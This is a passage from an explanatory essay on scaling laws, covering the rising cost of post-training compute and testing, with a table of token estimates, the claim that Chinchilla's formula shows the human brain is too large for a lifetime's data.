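Increases in post-training compute may not stay cheap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then be as expensive as increases in pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

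### Is the human brain too large for a lifetime's data?

Jacob Cannell's argument based on elephants and whales suggests that extra neurons stop being useful. He also says that Chinchilla's scaling law implies the human brain is already too large for the data a person gets in a lifetime. If so, brains may have stopped growing because children had too little experience to make use of more tissue.

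To test the claim, suppose that each synapse counts as a parameter and that a brain has 100 trillion synapses. At 20 tokens per parameter, the brain would need 2,000 trillion tokens. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 420 million seconds by the age of 20. Whether that provides enough tokens depends on how much experience counts as one token.

| What counts as a token | Tokens by age 20 | Brain size compared with the best for that much data |
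|---|---|---|
| One second of experience | 4 × 10⁸ | 5 million times too large |
| A hundredth of a second | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 50,000 times too large |
| One bit, if the senses deliver 10 million a second | 4 × 10¹⁵ | Half as large as it should be |

Counting neurons instead of synapses would change every row by a factor of more than 1,000. Researchers have no agreed way to convert brain tissue or experience into the formula's terms.

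*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* rejects the idea that raw sensory input makes up for how little data people seem to learn from. Caution about the last row is justified, since most of what the eyes send to the brain barely differs from what they sent a moment earlier. That redundancy is a reason to count only some of the bits, but it doesn't establish how many.

The law describes how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between size and data, so a network is "too large" only in the sense that the same compute would have been better used on a smaller network with more data. The larger network still does better than a smaller one trained on the same data, but the gain can be tiny. If one second of experience counts as one token, then under the 2022 formula doubling the brain would lower L by 0.0015, while doubling the person's experience would lower it by 0.28. If the formula applied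 to people, Cannell would be right that a larger brain would gain almost nothing.

The formula probably doesn't apply to brains. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to language models that learn to predict text, and it fails even for some of those. Five of the training runs that Besiroglu and colleagues examined had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their errors were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute. A brain that took in one token a second would have 0.000004 tokens per synapse.

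The formula also predicts that such a brain would learn language badly. L would be about 3.3, so the brain would typically give the right token a probability of 4%, compared with 14% for Chinchilla. Yet children speak fluently after a few years, although they aren't trained to guess tokens. Either they get much more useful data than one token a second, or their brains learn more from the same data than these networks do. Genes may help, because they lay out much of the brain's wiring before a child has learned anything, while a network's parameters start as random numbers.

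Experiments on language models therefore can't show how much ability a larger human brain would have added, or how many more descendants it would have brought. They do show that the benefit of size can depend heavily on how much there is to learn from, as it does in Muthukrishna's simulation. Developers who run short of data can look for more text, but a child needs more years to gain much more experience.
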